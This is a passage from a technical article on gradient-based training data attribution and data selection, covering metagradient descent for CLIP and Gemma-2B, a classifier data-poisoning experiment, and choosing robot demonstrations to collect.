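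A fairer test would retrain on each reduced dataset with many seeds, average the results, and compare them with TRAK, EK-FAC, and exact gradients averaged over seeds. This is feasible for the small classifier, which takes three to five minutes to train. Using 20 seeds for each of 300 reduced datasets would take 300 to 500 hours on one GPU.

The existing test is fair for investigating a single model, but less useful for choosing data for a future one.

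### Removing similar examples together

A more serious objection is that both studies removed random sets. In *How to Sketch a Learning Algorithm*, Gunn argues that random removals may not represent the most important uses, which often involve many closely related examples.

Gunn gives the example of an artist whose work is in the training data of a model that later generates something similar. To find out whether the artist's work was the cause, we would need to know how likely the output would have been if the model had been trained without any of it. Because the works resemble one another, the sum of their individual effects can differ from the effect of removing them all.

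An invented case shows how bad the error can be. Suppose ten documents state the same fact, and the probability that the model recalls it is

1 − 0.5^W

where W is the total weight of the ten documents. With all ten at full weight, the model almost always recalls the fact. The derivative with respect to each document's weight is 0.00068, since the other nine would suffice. The forecast drop after deleting all ten is 0.0068, but the true drop is 0.999. The forecast is too small by a factor of nearly 150.

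Removing a random 1% of the training data would rarely expose this error, because it would usually remove none of the ten documents and occasionally one. For a single document, the forecast drop is 0.00068 and the true drop is 0.00098, so the error is modest and the effect is tiny. A method could therefore have an LDS near 1 and still predict the effect of removing all ten together completely wrongly.

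The evidence from real models is thin, but in the microgpt experiment first-order terms poorly predicted the effect of deleting 18 related names. Those names were only 1.8% of the 1,000 used in training, and on other models the effect of removing random sets in that size range had been predictable.

Gunn adds that more computation can't reduce this kind of error, because the gradient is already exact. Higher-order terms can reduce it, but computing them takes many more training runs.

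When the group is known in advance, retraining once without the artist's work is simpler and takes one training run, while the gradient takes the compute of three to five. The gradient is more useful for screening, because a single calculation ranks all the examples and gives a rough forecast for any group. A researcher could then retrain without the few groups that look most important. This plan could also fail in the invented case, because each of the ten documents has a tiny gradient entry and the researcher might never notice the group in the ranking. Grouping similar documents before looking at the scores would help only if the sum of their entries were large.

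### How far the tests are from frontier training

None of these tests comes close to the scale of frontier-model pretraining. The Gemma-2B run used about 270,000 training examples, while Gunn notes that large AI models can have trillions. That run and the 7-billion-parameter run of Quirke and colleagues also trained only adapters, so neither run's gradient covers the pretraining data.

As training runs grow, checking a forecast becomes impractical before computing it does, because an LDS takes hundreds of runs. For models too large to retrain that many times, any evidence would have to come from a handful of retrained models, or from later stretches of training that start at a checkpoint.

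### Choosing data by following the gradient

Improving training data doesn't require accurately predicting the effect of each removal. A gradient that points in a useful direction may be enough, since it can be recomputed after every change to the data. Engstrom and colleagues call this repeated updating metagradient descent.

For data selection, they give each candidate example a count, which is the number of copies in the training set. A count of zero leaves the example out. Counts are whole numbers and have no derivatives, so the method works around them:

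1. Train a model on the current selection.
2. At one late step of training, add the loss of every candidate, multiplied by an extra weight of zero. This changes nothing in the run, but gives every candidate a derivative, including those the selection leaves out.
3. Compute the exact gradient of the loss on a set of target examples with respect to these extra weights.
4. For a random part of the candidates, add a copy if the entry is negative and remove one if it is positive.
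5. Train again on the new selection and repeat.

The exact gradient covers only the last part of the run. In the largest image experiment, the extra weights entered at step 2,800 of 3,125, and for Gemma-2B they entered 150 steps before the end. The derivative describes one additional use of an example at that step, and the method treats it as a guide to the value of including another copy of the example throughout training. Adding the weights late makes the backward pass much shorter, but the method can miss examples that help mainly at the start.

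With Gemma-2B, each round could alter a fifth of the counts, or about 54,000 of them. The first-order forecast may be poor for a change this large, but the next round starts with a new gradient and can reverse mistakes.

### Image–caption pairs

The image experiment used DataComp, a competition in which entrants choose the training data but all train the same model in the same way. The model is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. At the competition's small scale, the pool contained 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web. About a fifth had since disappeared, so Engstrom and colleagues used the rest.

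CLIP needs a more careful definition of an example's weight. Its loss compares each image with all the captions in the batch, so an image-caption pair also affects the losses of other pairs by serving as a wrong answer for them. Weighting only the pair's own loss would leave that influence unweighted, so the weight is also applied in the comparison terms.

The score is an average over 38 benchmarks. Many groups had worked on this problem, but metagradient descent beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten training on randomly chosen data. It overtook that entry in only a few rounds.

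This approach requires knowing the target tasks in advance. For most of the 38 tasks, the target examples came from the same source as the benchmark but were separate from the test questions. For example, the targets for the ImageNet test were ImageNet training images. The result shows that the gradient can be used to fit a dataset to known tasks, but not that the dataset would be better for unrelated ones.

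### Instruction data for Gemma-2B

The second experiment used the same 270,679 instruction examples as the removal tests. It compared training on all of them, on those selected by an earlier method called LESS, and on those selected by metagradient descent. The resulting models were evaluated on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
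|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gain on BBH is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. The BBH test had 920 questions, so a gain of 1.5 percentage points is about 14 questions. The standard error of an accuracy measured on that many questions is about 1.6 points. The MMLU test had 18,721 questions and a standard error below 0.4 points, so its gain of 1.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Neither standard error includes the variation between training seeds.

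Overfitting was a clear problem. The method adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on only 57 target questions for MMLU and 23 for BBH. With so many counts to adjust, it can find examples that happen to help with only those questions. Engstrom and colleagues saw the gap between the loss on target questions and the loss on separate validation questions widen over the rounds. They limited the overfitting by using only part of the target set in each round and by choosing the final round using the validation questions, which were also few. Driss and colleagues also saw overfitting with a target set of 3,000 comparisons, so a larger target set doesn't automatically prevent it.

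As in the experiments of Driss and colleagues, part of the advantage may come from revising the selection repeatedly rather than from the exactness of the gradient. Running the same procedure with an approximate gradient would test whether exactness helps.

### Harmful changes as a test

Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence about gradients through a whole training run, although it changes the contents of training examples instead of their weights. Engstrom and colleagues tried to damage a CIFAR-10 classifier by altering 1,000 of its 40,000 training images. They followed the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the altered images, and after each change they retrained the model from a new random start, with the data reshuffled.

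Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same limits, the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The altered images still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% when used in a standard training routine that had not been made smooth.

The damage persisted across seeds, whereas rankings of individual examples often change from seed to seed. This is probably because the attack accumulates many steps, each with a gradient from a different seed. Effects common to all the runs add up over these steps, while run-specific ones tend to cancel.

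### Deciding which robot demonstrations to collect

The work so far chooses from existing data. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the gradient to decide what to collect next. It trains robots by imitation. A person or a script performs a task with the robot, and a neural network learns to copy the recorded actions. Collecting these demonstrations is slow and may be hard where the robot will work, such as in someone's home.

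The method needs a few demonstrations of the target task. A vision-language model proposes related tasks that people can perform elsewhere, and the team collects a few demonstrations of each. The program then trains the robot's network and computes the gradient of its loss on the target demonstrations with respect to each collected demonstration's weight. It averages the gradient entries for each task, and the team collects the next batch from the task whose demonstrations, on average, do most to lower the target loss. The cycle repeats. From time to time, the program prompts the vision-language model for new proposals and includes the ranking of earlier tasks as a guide.

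Recomputing the gradient matters because further examples of a task become less valuable once the robot has enough of them. Reverse mode suits this calculation because it measures a single loss over all the target demonstrations. Each gradient took 10 to 15 minutes on four GPUs, while collecting a batch with a real robot took 15 to 30 minutes.

Dass and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks. The final networks succeeded in 68%, 70% and 57% of attempts, and the method matched or beat the best alternative at every amount of data. One alternative selected tasks by visual similarity, and another trained many networks to see how quickly each task improved performance. Eight roboticists with one to more than five years of experience also planned data collection for the same tasks. On average they did worse than the method, though individuals sometimes did better on a particular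 task.

On a real robot, the method improved average performance by about 25% over collecting data evenly across the proposed tasks. In a separate comparison that used only existing demonstrations, training on the method's selection also beat training on the entire collection, which included data from the target environment. Each real-robot result comes from only 20 attempts, so one more or one fewer success changes it by five percentage points.

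The gradient is only indirectly linked to success, because the program uses the loss on 3 to 50 target demonstrations as a substitute. It also differentiates through only a short stretch, typically 50 to 100 steps, at the end of a run of at most 500 steps. The network used in the final tests trains for 10,000 steps in simulation or 25,000 on the real robot.

Dass and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the average gradient score of each collected dataset and the success rate of the network trained on it. The correlations for the three simulated tasks were 0.75, 0.78 and −0.23. They point out that success rates for the third task varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. That task also had only three target demonstrations, fewer than any other task, so overfitting is another possible cause. The method still reached 68% success on it, mainly by collecting demonstrations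 of one task that was almost identical to the target.
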